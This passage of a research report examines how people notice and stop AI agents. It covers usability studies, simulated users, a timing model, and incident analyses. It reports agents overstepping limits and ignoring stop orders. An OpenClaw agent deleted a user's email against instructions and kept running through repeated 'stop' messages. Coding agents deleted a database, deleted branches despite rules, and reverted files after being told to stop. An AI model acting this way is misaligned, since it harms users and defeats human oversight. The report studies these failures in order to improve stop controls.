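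GPT-4 did worse than the human evaluators on the problems that matter most for stopping an agent. Across the two apps, it found 11 of the 19 problems under "User control and freedom", while the evaluators found 15. It found 6 of the 13 problems that involved more than one screen, while the evaluators found 11. In the price-list example, the path from the "Working" label to the square icon also crosses two screens.

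GPT-4 also raised many false alarms. The researchers rejected 95 of its reports, about a third, as not being usability problems, compared with nine from the human evaluators. The prompt may have contributed, because it required at least two problems for every principle, whether or not two existed. The coverage figures also somewhat favour GPT-4, because its own accepted findings were part of the list of known problems.

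Campos, Marques and Nakamura (2025), in *Will AI also replace inspectors?*, reported a less favourable result. Four expert inspectors, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash examined 16 screenshots of a prototype for children's intensive care. Of the 127 problems identified, the experts together found 72, Gemini found 55 and GPT-4o found 52. Together, the two models found only 33 of the experts' 72 problems, but they also found 55 that no expert had reported. About 8% of the experts' reports were false alarms, compared with 17% and 18% for the models.

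The two studies disagree about whether models beat a group of experts, but in both, the models found real problems that people had missed and reported more problems that didn't exist. Many of the false alarms in the second study concerned things that a screenshot cannot show. Seven of GPT-4o's 18 false alarms were reports that the system gave no feedback after an action. Someone evaluating a stop control needs to know whether it gives that feedback, and a model that sees only screenshots has to guess.

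Models that operate the interface themselves can see what a click does. In *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces*, Gao, Reinecke and colleagues (2026) had models explore copies of websites and give each a usability score. A coding agent had planted defects in some copies, including actions that users couldn't reverse. Without special training, two of the five models did worse than chance at telling the defective copies from the originals, and the other three did only slightly better. The best of the trained models scored 0.632 out of a perfect 1. Human designers are also an uncertain standard, because when 17 of them compared pairs of copies without planted defects, their agreement was only 0.308, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

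Some of the faults the models reported came from the models or the test setup rather than the website. A delay in the testing software could make a model misclick, which the model then reported as a fault in the website. On real websites, models ran into login checks that would not have troubled a person with an account. If a model reports that a stop button doesn't respond, somebody has to check whether the button or the model's click failed.

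*UXBench* (2026) proposes judging such reports by having a repair agent act on each critique and a scorer measure whether the interface improves. This would expose useless advice, but a measured improvement does not show that people can use the repaired interface.

### Language models as users

Other researchers use models in place of human participants. In *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough*, Zhong and colleagues compared 16 runs by GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with sessions by ten people, using two mobile apps and tasks designed around likely trouble spots. The people completed 88% of the tasks, GPT-4 completed all of them and Gemini completed 97%. The people's comments revealed ten points of confusion, while the model runs combined revealed three. People explored several options when unsure and misremembered where they had seen things. The models, which had a full record of earlier screens,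 went more directly to the answer.

It helped to have the models rate how confusing each screen was as they went along. When a model flagged a screen as confusing, the odds that people had also been confused there were roughly 2 to 7.5 times higher, depending on the run. Models may therefore be more useful for predicting where users will have trouble than for simulating that trouble.

Results can also vary widely within one tool. Zhong and colleagues report that SimUser, a system that simulates app users, identified 80% of the problems that people had found. *AppLooper* (2026) reports that, for a simple smartwatch interface, the similarity between simulated and real users' problems ranged from 35.7% to 100%, depending on the user group and the kind of problem.

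A first-click test comes closer to testing whether people can find a stop button. Participants see a picture of a screen and show where they would click to complete a task. In *What Would GPT Click*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) used GPT-4.1 to rerun 12 such studies, originally run with 3,431 people. The model's most common click matched the people's in 71% of tasks, but the distribution of clicks differed significantly in 53%. GPT-4.1 usually put most of its clicks on one element related to the wording of the task, and missed wrong clicks that many people had made. The newer GPT-5.2 spread its clicks more widely but matched people no better. All three authors work at UXtweak Research, whose company runs a platform for tests with real participants, so they have a commercial interest in the results.

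In the price-list example, a designer would want to know what share of owners click the wrong Stop button. A simulation that puts most of its clicks on one element can't estimate that share. GPT also had a written list of everything it could click, which no owner would get. The researchers provided the list because the models couldn't locate elements accurately in a picture. A faint icon that people would overlook appears on such a list as plainly as any other.

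Simulated users are also a poor guide to when people will trust an AI system. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compared open models with published results on how often people accept an AI's answer instead of looking it up. People accepted 90% of confidently worded answers about college mathematics, while one model accepted 5% and another 95%. In a second version of the test, even the closest model missed the human rates by 22.5 percentage points on average. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, so leading commercial models might do better.

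### Why a simulated user can't stand in for a distracted one

Human attention is hard to simulate with a model because the testing software sends the model the whole screen at every step. A real user might be answering a customer in another window, or might have turned away after ten uneventful minutes. A more capable model doesn't solve this, since it is probably even less likely to overlook a Stop button.

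A simulated user's reaction time mostly reflects the computing set-up. In the study by Gao and colleagues, each step took about five seconds, during which the software captured the screen, sent it to the model and carried out the reply. Faster hardware would shorten that time without making it a better estimate of how quickly a person reacts. A researcher could add a human-like delay, but would first have to measure it in people, and the simulation would then only reproduce that measurement.

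In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), people made 0.39 spontaneous remarks per 100 units of simulated time, while simulated users made 11.70, with time counted the same way for both. Because the simulated users spoke up thirty times as often, they would probably also object to an agent's mistake sooner than most people would.

### What an inspection can settle

An inspection can settle questions about the interface itself. If an evaluator has searched the screens, menus and help pages and found no way to pause the agent, the team doesn't need test users to confirm it. The same is true of an icon without a label, a button marked "Stop" that ends only part of the task, or a final message that leaves out what the agent has already sent. An inspection that finds no problems is weaker evidence, because evaluators often miss problems that others find.

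An inspection cannot establish whether a distracted person will find the stop control in time. The evaluator knows that the control should exist, is looking for it and may have an hour and a half, while the shop owner is serving a customer and has only until the next email goes out. Teams can use an inspection to fix missing and misleading controls before testing with users, so that participants don't spend their sessions looking for a button that doesn't exist.

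## Noticing a problem and finding the stop control in time

The shop owner whose agent is emailing last year's price list has to act before the next email goes out. The owner has to notice the mistake, decide to stop the agent, locate the stop control and activate it. The agent then takes some time to halt, which is the stop latency. A tester can time each of these parts, and the stop succeeds only if:

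notice + decide + locate + activate + stop latency < intervention window

The intervention window is the time between the first visible sign of a wrong action and the moment it takes effect. When an agent repeats a mistake, each repetition has its own window, and the total time a person takes to notice the problem and find the stop control determines how many repetitions get through.

### An illustrative calculation

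In a hypothetical example, an agent makes one irreversible change every 2 seconds, starting 2 seconds after the first visible sign of trouble. The user takes 6 seconds to notice the sign, 2 to decide to stop the agent, and 3 to locate and press the stop button. The agent takes another 4 seconds to halt, so it completes seven changes in the 15 seconds after the first sign. If the user needs 20 seconds to locate and press the button, the total is 32 seconds and the agent completes 16 changes, the last of them just as it halts.

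A better stop button could not have prevented the first change, because the user had only 2 seconds to stop it and took 6 to notice the problem. To prevent that change, the agent would have to show its plan or wait before acting. A button that is easy to find limits the damage, preventing nine changes in this example. In the slow case, making the agent halt instantly would have prevented only two. A team can therefore find out what to fix by timing each part separately.

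Real agents work at very different speeds. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds, while the user in the example needs 11 seconds just to press the button. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded a web agent that averaged 7.1 steps in 93 seconds on a set of standard tasks, or about 13 seconds per step. At that pace, an agent would take only one more step in 15 seconds.

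An average stopping time can hide failures because it leaves out participants who never stopped the agent. If half the participants stop it after 8 seconds and the other half never do, the average is still 8 seconds. The tester should add up each participant's times and report what share of all participants finished within the window. A median is also informative if the tester counts participants who never stopped the agent as slower than everyone else.

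### Measuring each part

| Part | Starts when | Ends when | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The first sign of the mistake appears on screen | The participant recognises that something is wrong | Screen recording, eye or focus tracking, remarks, questions afterwards |
| Decide | The participant recognises the problem | The participant starts looking for a way to stop the agent | Pointer movements, window switches, remarks |
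| Locate | The search starts | The pointer, finger or keyboard focus reaches the right control | Screen recording, log of clicks and key presses |
| Activate | The participant reaches the control | The interface registers the command | Event log |
| Stop latency | The interface registers the command | The agent has its last effect on the outside world | Log of the test mailbox or website |

All the logs and recordings have to share one clock, or the tester can't combine them. Measuring stop latency needs tests of its own.

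Noticing and deciding are the hardest parts to separate because both happen in the participant's head. When the evidence doesn't show when noticing ended and deciding began, it is safer to report a single time from the first sign of the mistake to the first move towards stopping the agent.

Eye tracking can show whether somebody looked at the trace, but not whether they understood it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze of 36 people as they completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied checks didn't catch. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 faults for which the researchers had a result. Across all participants, people moved their eyes less often when they fixed a fault than when they missed one. But the 16 people who fixed one fault and missed another moved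 their gaze to new points more often in the task where they succeeded.

Keyboard inactivity was a better sign of whether participants would fix the fault. They spent 62% of the time without typing in the tasks where they fixed it and 43% in the tasks where they missed it. They were reviewing finished code, so a pause could mean careful reading, but a pause while an agent is running could just as easily mean the user is looking at a phone.

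Participants' confidence ratings were little help, since they gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 to 34 of the 43 solutions that still contained the fault. A better question after a run is what, if anything, went wrong, because a participant who describes the planted mistake must have noticed it at some point. The tester can then replay the screen recording and ask the participant when they noticed it.

Focus tracking is cheaper than eye tracking. The computer records which window is active, so the tester knows when the participant switched to the agent's window, but not whether they read anything there. It also misses people who watch the agent on a second monitor while typing in another window.

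The order of the runs also affects whether people notice faults. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. The numbers are small, but they support relying on each person's first seeded error.

### Measuring whether people can find the control

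To measure findability separately, the tester can ask participants directly to stop a second run and time their response. The clock starts with the request, so the result contains almost no time for noticing or deciding. The tester records:

- the share of participants who reach the right control within the time limit
- how long they take
- whether their first click is on the right control
- which wrong controls they try
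- whether they need help

Wrong clicks matter even when the average time is short. A log that counts any press of a button marked "Stop" as a success would include a quick press by someone who had ended only the web browsing.

People can search for a control for the first time only once, so a tester comparing two designs needs a separate group of participants for each. Inviting the same people back some weeks later instead tests whether they remember where the control is.

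### Counting needless stops

An interface could make people stop an agent sooner simply by alarming them constantly. To detect this, the tester includes runs without errors and counts how many of those runs participants stop. In runs with a seeded error, the tester separately counts stops made before the error's first visible sign.

Suppose people using one design stop 18 of 20 faulty runs but also 12 of 20 correct ones, while people using another stop 15 faulty runs and one correct one. The first design may be better for an agent that sends payments, where a missed error does far more harm than an interruption. The second is probably better for an agent that gathers hotel prices.

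People can have good reasons to stop an agent during a correct run. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, seven participants paused the agent for time to take in what it was showing them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) lists common reasons people interrupted its coding agent, Claude Code. The largest group, 32%, wanted to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they already had enough help to continue alone. The tester should therefore ask participants why they stopped the agent before counting a stop as needless.

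### What hides the control

Sometimes a user can't find the stop control because there isn't one. Slack, a workplace messaging service, has a built-in stop button for agents, but it appears only if the agent's developer has subscribed the app to stop events. Otherwise, users see "a non-interactive loading indicator instead", according to Slack's *agent_session_stopped event*. Two agents in the same workspace can therefore look alike while they work, even though users can stop only one of them. A user who has learned to stop that one may waste seconds looking for the same button on the other. A tester has to check each agent separately, because a button described in the platform's documentation may be missing from a given agent.

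A stop control may also be visible only some of the time, or change place or label. Slack shows its button only while the agent is processing, so users can't find it in advance. Other products might label the control "Stop" in one view and "Cancel" in another, or move it when a side panel closes. The tester should capture the screen in every state, including planning, working and waiting for approval, and check where the control is in each.

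Many chat interfaces turn the Send button into a Stop button while the AI is working. This puts the stop control where the user last clicked, which is convenient if they understand that the button has changed. But if the button changes back to Send as soon as the user starts typing a correction, they lose the stop control just when they need it. A user who clicks Stop a moment after the agent finishes might also send a half-written message. Testers can check for both problems by typing half a sentence during a run and by clicking the button just as a run ends.

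The stop control may be in another window or on another device. In one case collected by Wang and colleagues, a man's Alexa speaker in Germany began playing music at full volume at 2 am while he was away. He couldn't stop it from his phone, and neighbours called the police, who unplugged it. In 81 of the 695 incidents they collected, users couldn't easily pause, redirect or constrain the system. Even a control on the screen may take much longer to reach with a screen reader.

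### Stopping a robot by voice

With a spoken stop command, people don't have to search for a button. In *Mirror Eyes*, Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025) asked 33 people to instruct a robot to put a can or a bottle on one of two plates. They told participants to watch the robot and say "stop" if it made a mistake. In four of the six trials, the robot picked up the wrong object or chose the wrong plate. In half the trials, the eyes on its screen also displayed an image of what it was looking at, which could reveal its next target.

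Participants said "stop" after an average of 9.47 seconds with these images and 10.32 seconds without them. The clock started when the robot began its action, before the mistake was visible, so these are not reaction times. The averages also combine two kinds of mistake, which participants stopped after 5.09 seconds for wrong objects and 15.17 seconds for wrong plates. The useful result is that participants stopped the robot 0.85 seconds sooner with the images, which gave them a better view of what it was about to do.

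The images could have saved much more time. When the robot chose the wrong plate, the fastest participant stopped it after 4.29 seconds with the images, compared with 14.09 seconds without them, because the eyes turned towards the plate long before the arm did. Most participants seemed to notice the eyes but were not sure enough to speak until the arm moved. Users of a software agent might hesitate in the same way after reading a doubtful step in its plan, and the agent might carry out the step before they were sure.

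The times themselves don't apply to a stop button on a screen. Participants stood in front of the robot with nothing else to do, knew that they were looking for mistakes, and knew which word to say. They could also see the arm moving towards the wrong plate, whereas a software agent can delete a file with no visible movement. The measurements ended when the person spoke, so they leave out the time the robot took to put down the object and halt. The closest equivalents in software are a spoken command and a keyboard shortcut that works from any window, because the user doesn't have to find a button first.

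The six trials included two correct actions that participants were not supposed to interrupt. Krüger and colleagues don't report how often people stopped those, so it isn't clear whether the images also led to needless stops.

### Watching an agent while doing something else

People who use an agent to save time will often be busy with another task. In *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 30 participants answered arithmetic questions in a browser during eight-minute sessions while a real agent entered scores into a spreadsheet. The researchers had instructed the agent to make two random errors in each column of 16 entries. The agent's window and Pause button sat behind the browser, and participants could not rearrange the windows.

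Participants earned 3 points for a correct entry and lost 12 for a wrong one. In pilot sessions, people overlooked errors when the penalty was smaller and avoided using the agent when the penalty was larger. The incentives in such a test can therefore influence the result as much as the interface does.

Participants used three versions of the interface, twice each. The first had only a chat window. The second added a small display that stayed visible over the browser and summarised the agent's progress in text. The third, Sidekick, had a similar display with screenshots and a colour that changed from green to red as problems accumulated. It also gave a spoken summary with a visual replay when the user returned to the agent.

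| Interface | Errors left in the spreadsheet | Task switches | Time watching the agent per switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 2.51 | 13.34 | 12.78 seconds |
| Chat and text display | 2.32 | 11.70 | 10.45 seconds |
| Sidekick | 1.31 | 12.48 | 8.63 seconds |

Sidekick left statistically significantly fewer errors than either alternative, but switching and watching time did not differ significantly. If each switch was a visit to the agent's window, people using only the chat checked it about every 36 seconds, for about 13 seconds each time. In the roughly 23 seconds between visits, the agent in the illustrative calculation could make 11 irreversible changes. For a busy user, noticing a problem could easily take longer than all the other parts together.

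The text display did little to help. One participant said it was impossible to do the calculations and see the text at the same time. Another said its unchanging colour "made it seem everything was fine". A poor status display may therefore make people slower to notice a problem by suggesting that they don't need to check.

The study doesn't show that Sidekick helped people press Pause sooner, because the researchers measured errors left in the spreadsheet rather than how long people took to stop the agent. Sidekick's replay could have helped participants correct wrong scores afterwards, and Sidekick also paused the agent automatically after more than eight faulty steps in a row. The display turned yellow only after more than three faulty steps in a row, so a single wrong score might have left it green.

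### Waits of about a minute

Users may look away even when an agent needs only a minute or so. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents every day. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions, and 11 said they switched to other work while waiting. Watching was tedious and didn't always help. Participants mostly found the traces illegible, and one said he missed the end of a run "all the time" even when he was watching for it.

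The researchers then asked 16 people to make videos or small web applications, with and without Sidecar, a side chat that lists decisions the agent has made and suggests ideas to explore. Participants waited for the agent 119 times, for a median of 76 seconds without Sidecar and 72 seconds with it. Without Sidecar, they spent 35% of their waiting time on other browser tabs and left the agent's tab in 26 of 56 waits. With it, they spent 13% of the time on other tabs and left in 7 of 63 waits.

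People who stay on the tab have a better chance of noticing a mistake, but they may not be watching the agent. Many participants paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code in the main chat, and they rated working with Sidecar as more mentally demanding. Six said it had helped them find unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. The researchers planted no errors, so there is no way to calculate what share of mistakes people caught or how quickly they reacted.

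In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, seven participants lost track of whether the agent was running, had stopped, had met an error or was waiting for them, even though they were watching it attentively. Someone who wrongly believes that an agent has stopped has no reason to look for the stop button.

### Why an interruption rate does not measure findability

Without running a test, a company can count how often its users interrupt an agent. Anthropic did this for Claude Code by measuring interruptions per turn, a stretch of the agent's work that typically lasts about 45 seconds. Users with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent act without any manual approval more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by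 750 sessions.

Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs changing. This is plausible, but Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The product's settings also pushed beginners towards approving every action, but according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans began using an automated check in place of most approval prompts in August. Interruption rates from before that change may not describe today's beginners.

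An interruption rate also doesn't show how often users needed to interrupt. Suppose two agents each complete 1,000 turns, and users interrupt each agent in 90 of them, always because it made a mistake. Both have an interruption rate of 9%. But if the first agent went wrong in 100 turns and the second in 300, users caught 90% of the first agent's mistakes and only 30% of the second's. A falling rate can mean that the agent is making fewer mistakes. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

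A user who doesn't stop an agent may have seen no need to, missed the problem, failed to find the stop control, or feared losing work. Counting interruptions doesn't distinguish these reasons, but a test with a deliberately planted error can.

| Why the user did not stop the agent | What the test would show |
|---|---|
| Saw no need | The participant describes the action correctly and considers it acceptable |
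| Missed the problem | The participant can't say what went wrong, but stops the agent easily when asked |
| Missed the control | The participant describes the mistake, and the recording shows a search or clicks on the wrong controls |
| Feared losing work | The participant noticed the mistake and knew where the control was, but says that stopping seemed too costly |

More detailed logs also may not show why a person rarely intervenes. Huq and colleagues recorded 400 runs in which 20 people worked with a web agent. They measured how often and when each person intervened, how much of the work the person did, and whether the person handed control back. One of the four groups they identified, the "hands-off" group, rarely intervened. These measures describe the behaviour well, but a person who trusts the agent and a person who can't find the pause button could produce the same log.

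Fear of losing work can keep people from using a control they have already found. Herrmann argues that people tend to avoid emergency stops because interrupting and restarting a process can be costly. His argument is conceptual, but a participant in Pu and colleagues' study described a similar reluctance. He held back new information from the agent "because then I interrupt it".

A tester can measure this reluctance by showing the same seeded error to two groups, one with a button that ends the task and one with a button that pauses it and says the work so far is safe. If both groups find their button equally quickly when asked, but more people in the second group use it when the error occurs, the team should reduce what people lose by stopping, since moving or enlarging the button would not help.

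## Whether the stop command works and the user can tell

When a participant presses the stop button, the interface usually changes at once. For example, the button may turn grey or the trace may show "Stopped". The tester still has to check whether the agent actually stopped and whether the participant understands the state in which the agent left the task.

### Four meanings of "Stopped"

If the inbox agent archives messages in batches of fifty and the user presses Stop halfway through the third batch, "stopped" could refer to any of four events.

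| Event | In the inbox | How a tester confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| The software receives the command | The program running the agent registers the request | An entry in the agent's event log |
| No new step begins | The agent doesn't start a fourth batch | No new request reaches the mailbox |
| Running steps end | The third batch halts or finishes, and nothing else is still working | The mailbox's own log shows no further changes |
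| Past effects are reversed | The archived messages return to the inbox | The mailbox matches a copy from before the run |

Each event can happen without the ones below it. The third can end in two ways. The agent will have archived 125 messages if it abandons the batch at once, or 150 if it finishes the batch first. The word "Stopped" would be accurate in both cases, but a user who takes it to mean that the messages have been returned won't look for them.

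### Why a typed "stop" may not stop anything

An agent works in a loop. A language model reads the instructions and the results so far and chooses an action, such as a command to archive fifty messages. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to what the model reads next. The model reads nothing while the command runs, so a message the user types then has to wait at least until the model's next turn. The model then has to interpret the message as an order to stop and act on it.

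A stop control enforced by software doesn't depend on how the model interprets it. The button, key or reserved word goes to the program that runs the agent's loop, and that program ends the loop whatever the model would have done next. In a chat window, users can't easily tell a reserved word from an ordinary message asking the model to stop, because they type both in the same box.

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps. According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, a message consisting only of "stop", "stop the agent" or one of about twenty other phrases aborts the run. By default, any other message sent during a run goes to the model at its next turn. Users can instead have these messages held until the run ends, but then an order to stop in unrecognised words would arrive after the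 agent had finished. They can also have every new message abort the run, which protects a user who panics but interrupts the agent when a user only wants to add a detail.

Matching whole phrases keeps a message like "Don't stop until you reach January" from ending the run, but users must know the phrases. Anthropic's *Commands Claude Tag understands* describes a stricter version for an agent that people address by name in a conversation. Its commands are exact words that begin with an exclamation mark, which people are unlikely to type by accident or guess in a hurry.

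Restrictions typed before a run have the same weakness as a typed stop command. Wang and colleagues describe a prohibition in a prompt as a request that the agent weighs against other requests and can override.

### The OpenClaw inbox incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost control of an OpenClaw agent while it was deleting her email. Her post about it on X drew close to 10 million views, according to Ahmed (2026) in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*.

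Yue ran the agent on a Mac mini and messaged it from her phone. It had worked well for weeks on what she called a toy inbox. Tom's Hardware reported that she then asked it to check her real inbox too, while it was archiving old mail in other accounts. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to".

The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. When a session grows too long for the model to read at once, the software replaces the earlier parts with a shorter version. Yue said the agent lost her original instruction in the process. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had also deleted every "be proactive" line she could find in the agent's instruction files beforehand. She wasn't sure whether she had missed one.

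Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's post with a description of the screenshots. The agent was running commands to find and remove mail, one of them with the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15". At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. She typed "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb". IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a later message to the agent, in which she said that it stopped only when she killed all the processes on the computer.

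PC Gamer reported that another user told her the single word "stop" would have worked. The program's code supports this. Before OpenClaw's change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the software compared each whole message with "/stop" and six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. It ignored capitalization, but any extra word prevented a match.

| Yue's message | Before the fix | First version of the fix | Current help page |
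|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not do that" | No match | No match | Stops the agent |
| "Stop don't do anything" | No match | Stops the agent | Stops the agent |
| "STOP OPENCLAW" | No match | Stops the agent | Stops the agent |

The developers responded within days. The first version of the fix included a check that "do not do that" would not stop the agent, but the release notes from OpenClaw (2026) list that phrase as a stop command, along with stop words in other languages. The release also accepts commands that end in punctuation, such as "STOP OPENCLAW!!!". The current help page no longer lists "wait", one of the original six words.

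It isn't clear what happened to Yue's messages after they failed to match. OpenClaw Newsletter (2026) reports that passing messages to a running agent became the default only in a release at the end of April, so hers may have waited in a queue while the agent worked. If they reached the model, they didn't make it stop. She had noticed the problem and told the agent to stop within minutes, in the same chat she used for all her other instructions. A test that ended when the participant sent a stop message would have counted this as a success.

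Accounts of the damage differ. Wang and colleagues write that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. The screenshots show commands for trashing messages, so Yue may have been able to recover some from Gmail's trash. These accounts draw on her posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer raised the possibility that the incident wasn't real.

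Afterwards the agent apologised and told Yue it had saved a "hard rule" in its memory to show a plan and get her approval before acting. But a rule saved in memory is more text for the model to read, so it can fail in the same way as the instruction that went missing.

### Failed stops among 695 reported incidents

Yue's case is one of the 695 that Wang and colleagues classified. They began with 3,754 records from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. They searched by product name, by the tag "agentic" and by the words "agent" and "bot" in titles, and had 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They then excluded 255 that involved no deployed agent, no actual harm, or no failure in the interaction with people.

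Two of the researchers described what went wrong in 200 randomly chosen incidents and grouped the descriptions into types of failure, ending with 12 after more than 16 rounds of revision. To check that others could apply the definitions consistently, both researchers independently coded the same 139 incidents. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the 12 types.

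They also coded how much the agent did on its own. In low-autonomy cases, the user took part in each of the agent's contributions. In high-autonomy cases, the agent led while the user delegated the task, approved proposals or watched. Four of the types directly concern stopping an agent.

| Type of failure | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited visibility: users can't tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do next | 38 | 19 | 19 | 0.85 |
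| Insufficient control: users can't easily pause, redirect or constrain it | 81 | 45 | 36 | 0.85 |
| No timely intervention: the failure is visible, but nobody has a real chance to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 | 0.91 |
| Intervention or handoff failure: an attempt to stop the agent or bring in a person doesn't restore control | 42 | 25 | 17 | 0.91 |

The researchers originally treated the last two types as one, but separated them because the people involved could have done different things. People had no time to act in the first type, whereas in the second they acted without success. A faster stop button might help with the first, but the second requires a stop button that works.

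Only some of the 42 failed interventions resemble a failed stop command. In most of the low-autonomy cases, a chatbot carried on after a user objected. For example, users of Replika, a companion chatbot, reported that it continued its sexual advances after they had rejected them. The high-autonomy cases are closer to a failed stop. In one, an Australian telecommunications company's software kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Stopping the software instantly would not have recalled the technicians already on the road.

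These counts can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because that would also require knowing how often people successfully stopped an agent, and successful stops rarely make the news. The 42 incidents are 6% of the 695 in this collection, not 6% of agent runs or of attempts to stop an agent. The public record probably over-represents severe outcomes, consumer products and incidents covered in English.

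The difference between 6 and 54 for untimely interventions fits the idea that agents working alone leave people less time to react, but most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer products. The researchers also checked 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection, which suggests the search missed about 230 in all. All 23 fitted the existing types, so the list of failure types is more reliable than the counts.

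People who regained control generally did so from outside the interface they had used to instruct the agent. Yue went to another computer, and police unplugged the Alexa speaker that was playing music at 2 am.

### What people thought their controls covered

Developers who report faults in coding agents often say what they expected a control to do, which news reports rarely record, and they may attach logs. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), the independent researcher Yan used such reports to reconstruct 30 episodes involving Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. A script ranked 1,161 public reports by how promising they looked, and Yan screened 106.

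Yan introduces the term "perceived control contract" for the boundary a person relies on when letting an agent continue without asking again. People infer this boundary from signals of very different strength, such as a rule that software enforces, an instruction typed to the model, a label on the screen, or the agent's past behaviour. A user may treat them all as one agreement, though software enforces only some.

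No report described someone noticing a problem before the action began. People noticed during the action in 9 episodes, after it but before further effects in 5, and only after damage had occurred in 16. The zero is partly due to Yan's selection criteria, which normally required an action with real consequences, so a developer who spotted a bad plan and cancelled it would probably not have qualified. The other counts are more informative because they show that many of these people noticed the problem too late to stop anything.

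Interventions contained the problem fully in 6 episodes, partly in 8 and not at all in 8. In 5 episodes nobody tried to intervene, and in 3 the outcome is unknown. About one in four of the 22 attempts with a known outcome fully succeeded.

One of the users typed "STOP" when Gemini CLI began making edits that nobody had requested. The agent stopped editing, then ran a command that reverted files to an earlier version without checking for unsaved work. In terms of the four events, the agent ended the edits but began a new step to reverse past effects, which could destroy the user's own changes. Software that enforced the stop would have ended the loop before the model could choose that step.

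Other stops didn't last. A Codex user halted a stalled compaction, but the next message restarted it. In another Codex case, one part of the system displayed an error for a change that another part had already completed. The error led to a retry, which duplicated the work. A display can therefore show that work has ended when it hasn't, or that it failed when it succeeded.

In only 3 of the 30 episodes did a control fail even though the person had understood it correctly. In one, a developer wrote rules to stop Gemini CLI from deleting branches, which are separate lines of work in a code project. The tool listed 14 such rules as active, but the agent still deleted a branch twice. Software enforcement can therefore fail too, so a tester has to try the forbidden action rather than read the settings page.

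In 17 episodes the control existed, but the person couldn't see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. One developer kept safety rules in a project's subfolders, as the documentation allowed. The rules loaded only when the agent opened files with one tool, but the agent edited the files with a different method, so the rules didn't load. A corrupted file reached the backups before anyone noticed. Gemini Spark's browser Stop button, which leaves the rest of the task running, could mislead a user in the same way. In the remaining ten episodes, people either treated a typed instruction as if software enforced it (five) or didn't know the agent could take a certain action (five).

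The 17-to-3 split suggests that showing people what each control covers would have helped in more of these cases than making existing controls more reliable. But one person did all the coding, with an AI assistant proposing some of the codes. Yan had planned to recode about a fifth of the episodes to check for consistency but didn't. A second coder might divide the episodes differently between "broken" and "unclear". One of the three broken controls was a schedule that started 116 runs despite a limit of 17, and the evidence for it is the reporter's own reading of the logs. The 30 episodes also come from 24 distinct technical faults, so some share a cause.

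### Measuring stop latency

A tester can measure stop latency largely without participants by using the real product with test accounts and a task long enough to interrupt. The tester has to identify the agent's last outside effect from the mailbox, website or file system, because the test also checks the agent's trace.

The tester repeats the stop in at least four situations.

| When the tester issues the stop | What could go wrong |
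|---|---|
| While the model is generating text | The text stops, but an action the model has already chosen still runs |
| While a command is running | The command finishes anyway, leaves a half-completed change, or continues in the background |
| While helper agents are active | The main agent stops, but agents that it started keep working |
| From a second device, such as a phone | The button is missing, the command arrives late, or the two screens show different states |

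OpenClaw shows why the second and third situations need separate tests. According to the documentation in the code fix, its stop command ends the current run, clears waiting messages, stops the helper agents the run started and reports how many it stopped. The tester can compare that number with the number of helpers that were running. According to the help page, however, users end background processes by asking the agent to do it. A program launched by the run may still be changing files after the run ends, and the user then depends on the model to process another request.

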